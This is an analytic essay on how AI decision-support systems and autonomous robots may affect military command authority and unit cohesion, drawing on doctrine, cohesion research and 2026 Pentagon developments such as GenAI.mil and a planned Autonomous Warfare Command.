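# How autonomous systems are expected to affect military command authority and unit cohesion

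## Command, cohesion and the AI systems entering military units

Command authority is a commander's recognised right to direct subordinates and use force, together with the subordinates' willingness to accept that direction. Unit cohesion is the set of bonds that keep a unit working together under stress. Both developed between people: officers gave orders, soldiers carried them out, and each could judge the other. Armed forces are now introducing software that recommends targets and drafts plans, and robots that scout, haul supplies and in some cases shoot. How will these systems affect officers' authority and the bonds between soldiers?

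Some officers and scholars expect autonomous systems to weaken command authority and unit cohesion. Researchers who surveyed Australian officer cadets in 2019 asked directly about both risks. Other officers and scholars expect the systems to keep commanders better informed and reduce soldiers' deaths, which would be unlikely to harm authority or cohesion. Much of this argument began before many units had the systems, so a good deal of it is forecast, even when it comes from experienced officers.

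### Command and control

Joint Publication 1 (2013), a founding document of American joint doctrine issued by the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, defines command as the lawful authority a commander holds over subordinates through rank or assignment. Command includes planning, organising and directing forces, and responsibility for the troops' health, welfare, morale and discipline.

Software cannot hold rank or be court-martialed, and in the strict legal sense it takes no authority from anyone. The worry is about the other half of command authority, subordinates' willingness to accept direction. A lieutenant's rank settles who may give the order, but how promptly and willingly soldiers carry it out depends a good deal on whether they think the lieutenant knows the job, and that opinion can change without any change to regulations.

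The US Army manual *Mission Command* (ADP 6-0, 2012) distinguishes the art of command from the science of control. It describes the art of command as the creative and skilful use of authority through decisions and leadership. A commander exercises it when judging, for example, whether a company that has lost its sergeant major can attack again the same night. The science of control consists of the systems and procedures that help a commander understand the situation and carry out the mission. It covers questions such as how much fuel a column burns, how long forty trucks need to cross a bridge and how far a radio reaches.

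AI enters on the control side, where much of the work was already calculation, but the line between control and command is not sharp. Suppose a program ranks three plans of attack. The ranking is arithmetic, but someone must first decide how many casualties a day's delay is worth. If that weighting is built into the program, whoever set it has taken over part of the art of command, and the commander reading the list may not know this.

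American and many allied forces also practise mission command, in which the superior states the purpose and leaves subordinates to decide how to achieve it. The commander's intent, a short statement of an operation's purpose and the result wanted, makes this workable by guiding subordinates when orders no longer fit the situation.

In a hypothetical example, a company commander orders a platoon leader, a lieutenant with about thirty-five soldiers, to occupy a hill north of a village by six in the morning. The commander also states the intent, which is to keep enemy vehicles away from the river crossing until the battalion's ambulances are over. At half past five the lieutenant finds an unmapped track south of the village, with enemy armoured vehicles moving along it towards the crossing. Soldiers on the hill could not see the track or fire on it. Enemy jamming has blocked the radio. The lieutenant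 abandons the hill, places the platoon's anti-tank weapons where the track meets the river road, and sends a runner to tell the company commander.

The lieutenant has disobeyed the order but acted on the commander's intent. The Army calls this disciplined initiative. It is disciplined because the lieutenant would have reported first if the radio had worked. It was possible only because the commander had explained the purpose of the order; if the commander had named only the hill, the lieutenant would have had nothing to reason from.

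Mission command also requires mutual trust. The commander must trust the lieutenant to depart from orders only for good reason, and the lieutenant must trust the commander to stand by that decision even if it turns out badly. The 2012 manual lists building cohesive teams through mutual trust first among its principles of mission command. By the Army's account, then, a technology that eroded trust between leaders and subordinates would damage command as well as cohesion.

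### Cohesion

Researchers classify cohesion by what holds people together and by whom it joins. In a 1993 RAND study of US military personnel policy, the psychologist Robert MacCoun separated task cohesion, a shared commitment to the job, from social cohesion, which is liking and closeness among members. A mortar crew whose members cannot stand one another but who fire quickly and accurately has high task cohesion and low social cohesion. Horizontal cohesion joins peers, while vertical cohesion joins leaders and the people they lead. Guy Siebold's widely used model, set out in *The Essence of Military Group Cohesion* (2007), includes both and adds soldiers' ties to the larger organisation.

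Armies care about cohesion because each soldier in combat has a strong personal reason to stay under cover. Infantry usually advance by having one group fire while another moves. The soldiers who move rely on the others to keep firing, and if enough of them doubt that will happen, nobody advances.

Edward Shils and Morris Janowitz provided the classic evidence in *Cohesion and Disintegration in the Wehrmacht in World War II* (1948). They concluded from interrogations of German prisoners that Wehrmacht soldiers fought on mainly while their immediate group held together and met their needs, and that Nazi ideology mattered less. The historian Omer Bartov objected in *Hitler's Army* (1991) that losses on the Eastern Front destroyed such groups faster than they could form, yet the divisions kept fighting.

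Researchers later disagreed about which kind of cohesion matters in combat. Leonard Wong and colleagues interviewed American soldiers soon after the 2003 invasion of Iraq and reported in *Why They Fight* (2003) that the soldiers fought for one another, out of close personal bonds. MacCoun, Elizabeth Kier and Aaron Belkin replied in 2006 that the research as a whole ties performance to task cohesion, and gives much less support to the idea that soldiers must like each other. If they are right, a robot that weakened soldiers' friendships would harm fighting power less than one that left soldiers unsure who was covering them. Friendship may still affect other things, such as whether people stay in the army.

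### Advice in the headquarters, robots in the platoon

Writers on military AI often conflate two kinds of system that affect different people. One is the decision-support system, software that analyses data and recommends targets, plans or actions for a person to accept or reject. The best-known example is the US military's Maven Smart System. Commanders and their staffs mostly use such software at headquarters, and a rifleman may never see it. It is likely to affect authority first, by changing who wins headquarters arguments and whether subordinates think the commander is making the decisions.

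Robots and weapons that deploy with a unit work among its soldiers, who must carry the batteries, guard the operator and decide whether to walk behind a robot. A human–machine team is a group of people and partly autonomous machines working together on one task. Such teams can affect cohesion more directly, although they also involve authority when a sergeant has to answer for what a machine did.

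Only some of these robots are autonomous weapon systems. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, in its 2023 version, reserves that term for weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. This excludes a tracked cart that follows a squad carrying its water, which is partly autonomous but not a weapon. It also excludes a small attack drone that a soldier steers into a trench by video, because the soldier selects the target.

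People usually describe the human's part by position relative to a "loop", the cycle of finding a target, deciding and firing. Human Rights Watch set out the three positions in *Losing Humanity* (2012). Take a drone that can recognise armoured vehicles:

- With a human *in* the loop, the drone shows the operator a vehicle and waits. It attacks only if the operator approves.
- With a human *on* the loop, the drone goes ahead by itself while the operator watches and can call it off.
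- With a human *out of* the loop, the operator launches the drone and has no further say.

Directive 3000.09 requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a human in the loop, though people often think it does, and it allows commanders to exercise their judgment before launch by choosing the area, time and type of target.

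The labels "in the loop", "on the loop" and "out of the loop" describe a person's formal role in a system, and they are a poor guide to how much thinking that person does. An operator who must approve eighty targets an hour has forty-five seconds for each. That operator is formally in the loop, but may in practice contribute about as much as someone who only monitors the system.

Armies do not choose freely how much control people keep over drones. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, estimates that drones carry out roughly 80 percent of strike missions on both sides in Ukraine. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* identifies the common weakness of today's unmanned systems as a "tether", the continuous link to an operator who flies, identifies targets and fires. Jamming, terrain or distance can cut the link, and most of the machines are then useless.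 The analysis extends this to every drone and ground robot, which goes too far, since the basic Shahed attack drone flies to coordinates that its crew enters before launch. Still, an army that loses its drones to jamming has a strong reason to let them finish the attack without an operator, whatever its officers think about authority.

Where a person still has a say, much depends on how they treat the machine's output. Automation bias is relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. It can lead a person to act on a wrong recommendation, or to miss a danger because the machine raised no alarm. Algorithm aversion is the opposite error of rejecting a machine's advice even when it is right or better than the alternative. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey named it in a 2015 paper, after finding that people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes avoided it even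 when they had also seen it outperform a human forecaster.

Calibrated trust is trust that matches how reliable a system is. It is hard to achieve because reliability changes with the setting. If a program identifies vehicles correctly 95% of the time in open desert but only 60% of the time in a town, an officer who trusts it equally in both places will trust it too much in the town, too little in the desert, or both. Commanders therefore need to know where the program fails, which they cannot learn from a manufacturer's single accuracy figure.

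### Adoption in late 2026

The most widespread military AI in the United States is GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform that gives service members, civilian staff and contractors access to commercial language models, chiefly for office work. The Pentagon opened it in December 2025 with Google's Gemini and added OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok at the end of August 2026. *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) described the expansion as pushing AI deeper into everyday military work.

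Officials have given inconsistent counts of GenAI.mil's users. In June Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, spoke of 1.5 million people "using AI every day" (DefenseScoop, 2026). *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026) reports that James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, told a conference on 22 September that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used the platform at some point, and that about half a million used generative AI nearly every day. Within two days, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) attributed that weekly figure to a top department official. A weekly count cannot exceed the number of people who have ever used the platform, so Mazol's total was probably out of date. His half-million figure is more informative because it separates people who work with these models from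 people who have tried them once.

The platform's half a million daily users are little evidence of a change in command, since drafting a leave policy with a chatbot does not affect an officer's authority. Two developments bring the platform closer to command. Mazol said that the department would extend frontier models, the most capable on the market, to its secret and top-secret networks, where staffs do much of their operational planning. Personnel have also been building agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on a user's behalf. The Department of War, as the Pentagon now calls itself, counted hundreds of thousands of them within the platform's first six months. Cameron Stanley, its chief digital and AI officer, told the September conference that the spread of AI into everything "scares me", but the reason Stanley gave was a shortage of computing power.

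On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a plan for an Autonomous Warfare Command in a speech to junior officers and enlisted leaders at Quantico, Virginia. According to Reuters' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* (2026), it would build and provide autonomous and robotic systems for the whole US military under a four-star officer, the highest current rank. The United States has eleven combatant commands, which are joint headquarters each responsible for a region or a function. It last added one, for space, in 2019.

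The Pentagon has not yet created the Autonomous Warfare Command, despite the headline's use of "creates". It wants the command running by October 2027 and needs approval from Congress, as Weeks (2026) noted in *Pentagon Announces Plan To Launch ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’ To Leverage ‘Super Intelligence’*, on the advocacy site Antiwar.com. The start-up money is to come from a budget bill whose passage was in doubt when Myers (2026) examined the plan in late October in *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command*. Work continues, and on 2 December Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported new guidance from the leaders of Project Agincourt, a Pentagon effort under Owen West. A smaller body with nearly the same name, the Southcom Autonomous Warfare Command, already exists. The general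 in charge of US forces in Latin America and the Caribbean ordered its creation in April for that region alone.

*Hegseth, service secretaries discuss 'generational change' of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026) reports that each of the armed services is also to set up its own component of the new command. For the lieutenant at the river crossing, the arrangement of headquarters matters less than which unit the robot operators belong to. Operators who belong to the platoon train, eat and come under fire with it. If a specialist unit lends them for a week, the lieutenant may have full authority to direct them but still be a stranger to them when the radio fails.

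## Arguments about whether AI takes authority away from commanders

Writers who warn that AI will take authority away from commanders mean different kinds of authority. Formal authority is the legal right to give orders and the duty to answer for them. Influence is how much a commander's own choices affect what happens. Standing is the regard in which subordinates hold a commander, which largely determines how willingly they follow. A colonel who approves every strike a program proposes has full formal authority but almost no influence over which strikes take place, and may lose standing if subordinates notice.

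Australian doctrine, quoted in *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026), makes a similar distinction. It lists three things a commander has (responsibility, authority and accountability) and two things a commander does (make decisions and lead). Software holds no legal authority, so most of the argument is about deciding and leading.

### Deference

Suppose a program that combines drone video, satellite pictures and intercepted signals reports an enemy artillery battery in a wood. The brigade's intelligence officer, a captain, doubts the report because the ground there is too soft for guns. The commander must decide whether to trust the captain or the system, which has been right nine times out of ten. Most people will understand if the commander follows the system and it is wrong, but the commander will have to explain the decision to an inquiry if he or she overrules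 the system and soldiers die.

The philosophers Sparrow and Henschke (2023) argue in *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs* that choices like this accumulate until the machine's advice has "the psychological, or even normative and institutional, force of orders". They reason that the machine draws on more sensors than any person can and is usually right, and that people trust a usually reliable machine too much. Their moral premise is that once the system is good enough, a soldier who overrides it puts other soldiers at risk. They are writing about small units in combat, but the reasoning applies at least as well to a headquarters, where the machine becomes the authority on the facts and the commander approves the decisions that follow from them.

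Johnson (2022), in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, adds that people defer more to automated systems when they are stressed and short of time, and that they may come to see the system as an expert whose instructions they should follow even against the evidence. Johnson, who teaches strategic studies at Aberdeen, gives one example of operators deferring to a system and one of an officer overruling it. In 2003 a Patriot missile battery's automated system mistook an American F-18 for an enemy, the operators did not correct it, and the pilot died. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that an automated warning of American missiles was false. Two cases cannot show how often officers defer, and measuring that requires experiments.

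Commanders have long deferred to experts without giving up their authority. Eisenhower, for example, postponed the Normandy landings by a day on the advice of a meteorologist, James Stagg. *Fighting with Data* (Pfaff 2026), a US Army War College monograph, makes a similar argument about modern tools. It argues that commanders already use many tools whose workings they do not understand, and can trust them because somebody has calibrated them, procedures limit their use, and colleagues check the results.

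Pfaff also identifies a limit to this reply, using a distinction between puzzles and mysteries from the economists John Kay and Mervyn King. A puzzle, such as whether the object in a photograph is a tank, has a right answer that a person can check the machine against. A mystery, such as what the enemy general intends, may have no answer that anyone can confirm, even afterwards. A plan that failed may still have been the best one available, and a plan that worked may have relied on a coincidence. Pfaff recalls an image classifier that seemed to tell huskies from wolves but was really detecting snow in the background, which researchers could discover by looking at the pictures. A commander has no comparable way to check a machine's estimate of enemy intentions, and a record of accuracy in identifying tanks is little help.

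Deference of this kind threatens a commander's influence but not their formal authority. Its effect on their standing probably depends on whether they can still explain a decision to the people who must carry it out, as Eisenhower could.

### Time

Deference might do little harm if officers had time to check the recommendations. For example, an officer who had to approve or reject 40 strike recommendations during an eight-hour shift would have 12 minutes for each. In that time the officer could study the imagery, phone the nearest unit and ask a military lawyer about a clinic next to the target. If there were 800 recommendations, the officer would have 36 seconds for each and could do little more than read the screen.

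If one recommendation in twenty is wrong, the slow shift contains two errors, and the officer has a fair chance of catching both. The fast shift contains 40 errors. If the officer picks 40 of the 800 recommendations at random, spends 12 minutes on each and approves the other 760 unread, the officer can expect that two of the errors will be among those 40. The other 38 will be approved under the officer's signature. The officer has the same formal authority on both shifts, but scrutinizes every recommendation on the slow shift and only one in twenty on the fast shift.

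Thomas Adams argued in 2001, before the present systems existed, that machines would speed up battle until people could no longer keep up. Sparrow and Henschke build on that claim. According to this argument, an army that pauses to think loses to one that does not, so each side gives machines more decisions than it would like.

More reviewers could give all 800 recommendations 12 minutes each, but this would take 160 hours, or twenty officers working eight-hour shifts. Armies have shown more interest in using AI to reduce staff, and a headquarters that buys software partly for that reason is unlikely to hire more people to check it. Pfaff cites a 2024 Georgetown University study of the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, whose fire support section used AI to do with 20 people what had taken far more during the Iraq War.

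A stronger answer is that the officer can set rules instead of approving every case. The officer might let the program pass on any armoured vehicle more than 500 metres from a building and hold everything else for a person. If that leaves 40 cases, the officer again has 12 minutes for each, and the rule has governed the other 760. The officer's influence may even have grown, since one person's judgement now shapes all 800 decisions. Sparrow and Henschke themselves point out that in some engagements every tank in the area is a legitimate target and that existing AI can tell tanks from civilian objects. But the rule relies on the program to sort the cases correctly. If the program mistakes a bus for an armoured vehicle, that mistake can also keep the bus from being held for a person to check.

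Johnson disputes the premise that speed is what matters. American officers often describe decisions with the OODA loop, a cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting that the US Air Force colonel John Boyd devised. The popular lesson is that whoever completes the cycle faster wins, but Johnson argues that Boyd put most weight on orientation, the stage at which people use experience, culture and new information to interpret what they see. Software speeds up observation, but Johnson thinks it does much less for orientation because wars seldom repeat themselves closely enough for past data to be a guide. Boyd also held that higher headquarters should work at a slower pace than the units below them.

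Mission command already lets units act quickly without automating the decision, because subordinates who know the commander's purpose do not wait for permission. This is a good argument against automating for speed when people have time to act, but it does not help a ship's crew with a missile twenty seconds away.

### Centralisation

Live data can also move authority up the chain of command. In the earlier example of the lieutenant who found enemy armour on an unmapped track, a brigade commander with a drone feed of the village and a working radio would see the vehicles first and order the platoon to the river road. The platoon would end up in the same place, perhaps ten minutes sooner. But the lieutenant would learn to wait for orders from brigade, and the platoon sergeant would learn that the brigade commander's orders count more than the lieutenant's.

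Johnson calls senior officers who do this "tactical generals", a phrase in use since at least 2009. The opposite is the "strategic corporal", described in 1999 by Charles Krulak, then head of the US Marine Corps. This is a junior leader whose decisions on one street can have political consequences, so the service must train them to decide well. It is easy to accept Johnson's premises that senior commanders now see far more of the tactical picture, will answer for a disaster, and naturally believe that nobody understands the commander's intent better than they do. Johnson accepts that a general who steps in at the right moment may do good, but thinks this is hard to distinguish from meddling.

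Johnson also warns that junior leaders who must judge an algorithm's reliability in the middle of a fight may ignore its recommendations or change its settings without permission, and so work against their superiors' aims. Senior commanders who fear this have another reason to intervene.

In this argument, the general gains influence, the lieutenant loses influence and standing, and the machine gains neither. Formal authority hardly changes, because the general always had the right to give the order.

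It is harder to say how much AI contributes to the centralization of command. General Mark Milley, then the US Army's chief of staff, called the Army "overly centralized, overly bureaucratic, and overly risk averse" in 2017, before the current systems existed. Radios, video links and a fear of blame had been enough to centralize it. AI may make the problem worse by letting a senior commander oversee more at once. One person can watch only a few video feeds, but software can monitor hundreds and alert the commander to the interesting one.

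AI can also strengthen decentralised command by giving junior leaders good information without overwhelming them, according to *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage through AI-Driven Data Management*, an article from the US Army War College's press. The article sketches a scene in which a soldier named Shevchenko receives a short warning of a probable artillery staging point and requests a strike through DELTA, a Ukrainian battle-management system. Analysts at headquarters are still working through the full picture, but Shevchenko doesn't need it because the software has picked out the relevant part.

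The reply is persuasive about what the technology permits, but which way an army uses it will depend on the army's habits, as officers have had a chance to see in the war in Ukraine. In the scene itself, somebody has decided what counts as relevant to Shevchenko, and a soldier who sees only that selection cannot tell what it left out. Authority that appears to have moved down to the soldier may instead have moved to whoever configured the filter.

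When jamming cuts radio contact with a platoon, a general cannot micromanage it. But the platoon's leader must then make decisions alone, possibly for the first time.

### Lost practice

Officers learn judgement by making decisions and finding out which ones were wrong. If software or a distant general makes the decisions, lieutenants and captains get less of this practice before they become colonels and generals some twenty years later. Johnson warns that officers who have grown used to intervention from above will lack the experience they need when communications fail.

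Pfaff, who generally supports these systems, makes the same point about software. Drawing on work by the philosopher John Zerilli and colleagues, Pfaff notes that skills decay when people stop using them and may be hard to recover. A very reliable system may be more dangerous than a mediocre one because people stop checking for faults when they rarely see any. Pfaff compares the result to a story about the Natufians, prehistoric hunters of the eastern Mediterranean, who spared female gazelles so that the herd would last and killed the largest males. This made sense each season, but each generation of gazelles was smaller than the one before, until the herd could no longer feed the hunters.

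Militaries can lose some skills, such as shoeing horses, without harm, but they sometimes find out late that they still need a skill they stopped teaching. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching celestial navigation in the late 1990s, when satellite positioning seemed to have replaced it, and brought it back in 2015, partly because an enemy might disrupt the satellites.

A better reply draws on Pfaff's account of staff work, in which staffs have traditionally spent much of their time collecting reports, comparing them and plotting them on a map. If machines do that, officers can spend longer interpreting the results and deciding how much risk to accept. A captain who used to prepare overlays all night and discuss the plan for ten minutes might get more practice in judgement.

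Whether this works depends on how officers come to understand a situation. To show that thinking can take place partly in tools, Pfaff repeats the physicist Richard Feynman's remark that his written notes were his actual calculations, not a record of them. The remark also suggests that a captain who no longer plots the enemy's positions may lose some of the understanding that plotting produced.

If officers lose practice at making decisions, the harm would take longer to appear than any other in this debate. A brigade could adopt the software and perform better for a decade because its senior officers had learned to command without it, so good early results would not refute the argument. If the argument is right, later commanders would lose both influence and standing, since experienced sergeants soon recognise a lieutenant who cannot make decisions.

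### Diffused responsibility

If one of the 38 unexamined errors kills a family, each person involved can truthfully point to someone else's part in it. A contractor labelled the training images, and engineers set how confident the program must be before it recommends a strike. A staff officer drew the boundary of the search area. The officer who reviewed the recommendation had 36 seconds, and the commander had approved the whole procedure months earlier.

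Sparrow and Henschke consider the problem from the perspective of parents who want to know whom to blame after a machine sent their child into battle and the child died. If philosophy cannot answer that question, Sparrow and Henschke expect the law to do so by holding someone further up the chain of command responsible. Hepworth and colleagues deny that there is a gap in responsibility. They argue that people decide to build, test, buy and deploy a system, so a chain of human responsibility always leads to the point of use.

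Somebody can always be named as responsible for a death, but that person may not have been able to prevent it. Navies hold a captain responsible when a ship runs aground, even if the captain was asleep, and most sailors think this fair. The captain trained the officer on watch, judged that officer fit for the job, left instructions and could have relieved the officer at any time. A battalion commander who receives a targeting program from the Pentagon is still responsible but usually has much less influence over the outcome. The commander did not choose the program, cannot inspect it and may not have permission to switch it off.

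AI threatens a commander's standing more directly, because mission command depends on subordinates trusting the commander to stand by them. A commander who explains a bad strike by saying that the system recommended it gives subordinates reason to expect that the commander will also avoid responsibility when their own decisions go wrong.

### The minotaur argument

Sparrow and Henschke go further and argue that machines may come to direct human soldiers. The defence analyst Paul Scharre had described the best human–machine teams as "centaurs", with a human head and a machine's body, because a person leads and the robots carry out the work. Sparrow and Henschke expect many teams to be "minotaurs", with a machine's head and human bodies.

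Their case begins with the observation, made in 2023, that software was improving at identifying targets and setting priorities faster than robots were improving at crossing mud, loading ammunition or clearing a building. An army that automates what it can will therefore automate much of its planning before its physical work. Amazon's warehouses already work this way. Algorithms determine where each item is stored and direct workers, through handheld devices, to the items they need to fetch. Workers could not find the goods without the software, because it places them wherever that will save time.

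The military equivalent might be a gun crew that hauls and loads a weapon while a computer chooses the targets and aims, or an infantry squad with headsets. The US Army was developing a mixed-reality headset, and in January 2022 it asked companies about adding target detection, tactical predictions and a "digital battlefield assistant". Sparrow and Henschke doubt that such a system would remain only an assistant for long, given their arguments about deference.

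If minotaur teams win more often and lose fewer people, commanders have both a competitive and an ethical reason to use them, and one who refuses sacrifices soldiers' lives for a principle. Sparrow and Henschke find the prospect troubling but think it unclear whether armies should resist it. They also suspect that some teams described as centaurs are already minotaurs. Scharre's examples of a centaur include the US Army's C-RAM, a radar-directed gun that destroys incoming rockets and mortar shells after a person authorises the engagement. Sparrow and Henschke argue that if the person practically never refuses, the machine is in charge and the team is a minotaur.

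An essay in Military Strategy Magazine challenges a related prediction, that commanders will become agents who carry out strategies they cannot understand. The prediction assumes that large language models are suited to planning campaigns, and that armies will let software built only on such models make staff decisions. The essay questions both assumptions in the near term, citing experiments at the US Army War College. One reason for caution, according to Pfaff, is that a planning tool that is only a language model guesses how long a column will take to cross a range of hills instead of calculating it. These are real faults in particular products, but they are weak grounds for a long-term forecast, because engineers can connect a language model to a route calculator.

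The minotaur argument has a different weakness because it depends on robots staying clumsy. If robots learn to handle mud and stairs, armies can replace the human soldiers too, and the minotaur becomes a temporary stage. Sparrow and Henschke anticipate this possibility, and worry that the software needed to make robots agile would also make machines better at directing operations.

They also concede that the answer depends on which unit counts as the team. A squad that takes directions from an AI squad leader is a minotaur, but the company it belongs to may be a centaur because its captain is human.

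### Whether obeying a machine undermines command

That concession raises the question of whether a low-ranking soldier who follows an instruction from a headset is obeying the machine or obeying the captain through it. Armies have long passed orders through things and people with no authority of their own to command, such as bugles and staff officers who sign "for the commander."

The comparison holds as long as the commander has decided the purpose of the order. A captain might tell the system to get three squads across a street before dusk and keep them out of sight of a tower. The system directs one squad by headset to go through a bakery. If a soldier asks why, the lieutenant can explain the route by referring to the captain's purpose, and the system has only transmitted command.

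The system might send one squad across the open street because drawing fire from the tower gives the other two better odds. Commanders sometimes have to make such choices, and the captain might have made the same one. But in this case the captain did not weigh one squad against the others and may not know that there was a choice, so the system has replaced command even though no regulation has changed.

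A soldier who ignores an AI's instructions over a headset disobeys no one unless an officer has ordered the company to follow them. Such an order keeps formal authority in human hands but does less to preserve officers' standing. Sparrow and Henschke consider the objection that machines would hold arbitrary power over people because they cannot give reasons or answer objections. They reply that human generals also send soldiers to their deaths without explaining themselves. That is true of generals, whom most soldiers never meet, but a lieutenant who orders a squad into the street can usually say why, will have to face the survivors, and often goes too.

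*AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military (Part 2)*, a US Army War College podcast with Lushenko, Sparrow and Henschke, extends the point to people outside the army. Sparrow imagines asking a soldier at a checkpoint in an occupied town why they are there and hearing "A computer told me to be here." Sparrow thinks this answer would badly damage relations with the townspeople, and it might not satisfy the soldier either. Both reactions are predictions, and people who grew up taking directions from a phone may mind less than Sparrow expects.

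### Why cheaper prediction could make judgement more valuable

The economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay reach nearly the opposite conclusion about the same technology, arguing in *Prediction and Judgment* (2022) that AI makes people more important in war. They divide a decision into four parts, according to a summary from Georgia Tech, Lindsay's university. Data describe the situation, prediction fills in what the data leave out, judgement determines which action best serves one's goals and values, and action carries out that choice.

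Machine learning makes prediction easier, which makes good data and clear judgement more valuable because prediction needs both. If a program estimates a 70 percent chance that an enemy company holds a bridge, somebody must still decide whether the bridge is worth thirty casualties, which is not a fact the program can look up. If the program makes a hundred such predictions a day where scouts used to make three, people will have more of these decisions to make.

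War also lacks much of what prediction needs, because enemies hide and deceive, and allies disagree about what they want. Goldfarb and Lindsay therefore expect armies that rely on AI to face a lot of uncertainty, friction and controversy, which people will have to deal with. If they are right, commanders will have more to do than before, and the forecast that officers will merely approve what AI recommends is wrong, because prediction is only one part of a decision.

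This is the best argument against the pessimists, but it shows only that good decisions require human judgement, not that armies will supply it. The officer with 36 seconds per recommendation has no time to use his or her judgement, however valuable it is. The judgement also may not be entirely the commander's, since engineers may already have built part of it into the program's settings. Johnson agrees that AI makes human involvement more important but still expects armies to erode it. Johnson also doubts that prediction and judgement will stay separate in practice. Tired people delegate more than they meant to, and a system that chooses what to display influences the judgement of the people using it.

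### Thinking spread across a staff

Pfaff questions an assumption that both sides tend to share, that a commander once did the thinking and a machine now threatens to take it over. The US Army's targeting manual lists 26 roles in choosing, finding and striking targets and assessing the results. An intelligence officer estimates what the enemy is doing, an operations officer fits strikes to the movement of troops, a fire support coordinator ranks the targets, and a lawyer checks them. No one in the headquarters knows everything that its members have worked out together. Pfaff compares this with the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins's study of ship navigation, in which the crew, charts and instruments together fix the ship's position.

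Military command was already collective, and AI changes who does which part of the work. In Pfaff's opening example, a program sorts information while soldiers propose explanations and judge the risk. The program flags armoured vehicles in a valley that are spaced too widely for defence and too irregularly for attack. Soldiers in the operations centre suggest that the vehicles may be a feint, or may be guarding something valuable such as air defences. They set the program to look for radio signals and supply trucks that would fit either explanation, and it revises its estimate as reports come in.

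If Pfaff is right, commanders can lose much of the thinking to AI without losing command, because they never did most of it themselves. Their role was to set the purpose and priorities and to accept risk, and they would still do that. This account answers the fear about deference better than it answers the other fears.

Pfaff's argument addresses other fears less well. Pfaff calls the older, slower headquarters in the monograph an intentional straw man, so the contrast between old and new is sharper there than it would be in a real command post. Pfaff also acknowledges that spreading the thinking more widely makes it harder to notice a mistake or to know who made it. As a remedy, Pfaff proposes judging the whole arrangement of people and machines by its "fit" with the battlefield, meaning whether it represents events clearly, helps people form plausible explanations, and corrects itself.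 Pfaff watched the XVIII Airborne Corps experiment with such systems over four years, but the measures of fit are proposals. They would also reveal little about the commander's standing, because a staff could score well on every measure while its soldiers wondered who was in charge.

### Commanding machines as subordinates

In a chapter published in April 2026, Hepworth and colleagues argue that armies should aim for "meaningful human command" of autonomous weapons rather than "meaningful human control". Diplomats and lawyers have discussed the latter for years, and they usually mean that a person can watch a weapon and step in. Hepworth and colleagues think this standard fits war badly because it needs a communications link that the enemy will jam, and it gives up the speed that was the reason for using the machine. They add that officers do not control their subordinates this way. Under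 their proposal, the commander gives the machine a purpose and limits, as in mission command, and leaves it to work out the rest. Kate Devitt had used the phrase "meaningful human command" in 2023 in a somewhat different sense.

In a fictional example, a soldier needs surgery at once, and helicopters cannot fly because of enemy missiles. The commander tells an unmanned ground vehicle, in ordinary speech, to take the casualty to a field hospital. The vehicle offers three routes, and the commander picks the one with moderate speed and concealment. The vehicle must favour concealment over speed and report if its exposure rises above the normal limit or if a detour would add more than 5 percent to the journey.

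The vehicle slows down when its wheels raise dust, which adds 2 to 3 percent and is within its discretion. Then a fallen tree blocks the track. A detour would add 7 percent, so the vehicle sends a message, but the message does not get through. The vehicle takes the detour anyway, and the commander approves when the news arrives. The vehicle is in much the same position as the lieutenant at the river crossing.

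The chapter uses the story to revise Robert Bunker's 2020 assessment of which principles of mission command could apply to armed robots. Bunker concluded that risk acceptance could apply and mutual trust could not, and he gave a mixed verdict on shared understanding, commander's intent, mission orders and disciplined initiative. Hepworth and colleagues conclude that all four principles with mixed verdicts can apply, with the qualification that a machine's understanding and initiative are functional and bounded. They still rule out mutual trust because the vehicle cannot trust the commander, even though the commander can have confidence in the vehicle.

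A story in which the vehicle succeeds is weak support for changing four verdicts. If the casualty had died on the detour, the same act might have looked like a malfunction. The chapter also treats risk too quickly when it argues that machines are suited to accepting risk because they can calculate it. In mission command, accepting a risk means being prepared to answer for the result, which is different from calculating it. The lieutenant who abandons the hill accepts a risk, but the vehicle has nothing to lose, and the commander has accepted the risk on its behalf.

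The proposal is still a better account of where authority should lie than one in which an officer approves 800 recommendations. It protects formal authority by making the commander answerable for the instructions and limits. It also protects influence, provided the machine can interpret a purpose, which the chapter treats as a problem for further research. The lack of mutual trust may matter less than it first appears, because a vehicle does not need reassurance before it takes a risk.

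In the story, soldiers watch uneasily as an autonomous vehicle drives off with their unconscious friend. Hepworth and colleagues also expect robots to carry the equivalent of a rank, to show what each is fit to do and where it belongs in the flow of information. Their proposal covers a captain who gives orders to a vehicle, but it does not settle what a private should do when a vehicle with a rank and a casualty aboard tells the private to clear the road.

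## Theory and laboratory studies of cohesion in teams that include machines

An officer cannot make soldiers rely on one another by ordering them to. Military sociologists have been trying to explain where that reliance comes from since the 1940s, but they have written almost entirely about units of people. They usually trace it to shared hardship, soldiers' dependence on one another for survival, confidence in leaders, or drill. Adding a machine to the unit could affect each of these differently.

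### How soldiers come to rely on one another

In the older account, which goes back to Shils and Janowitz's study of the Wehrmacht, soldiers who live and suffer together become close, and each keeps fighting partly for fear of betraying the others. Leaders matter too. In *Why They Fight* (2003), Wong and colleagues concluded that American soldiers in Iraq trusted their leaders and the army as well as each other.

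The sociologist Anthony King (2006), in *The Word of Command*, thinks this account neglects training. He points out that football hooligans also have male bonding rituals and a taste for violence, yet a gang of them could not fight like a group of soldiers, because soldiers have practised collective drills.

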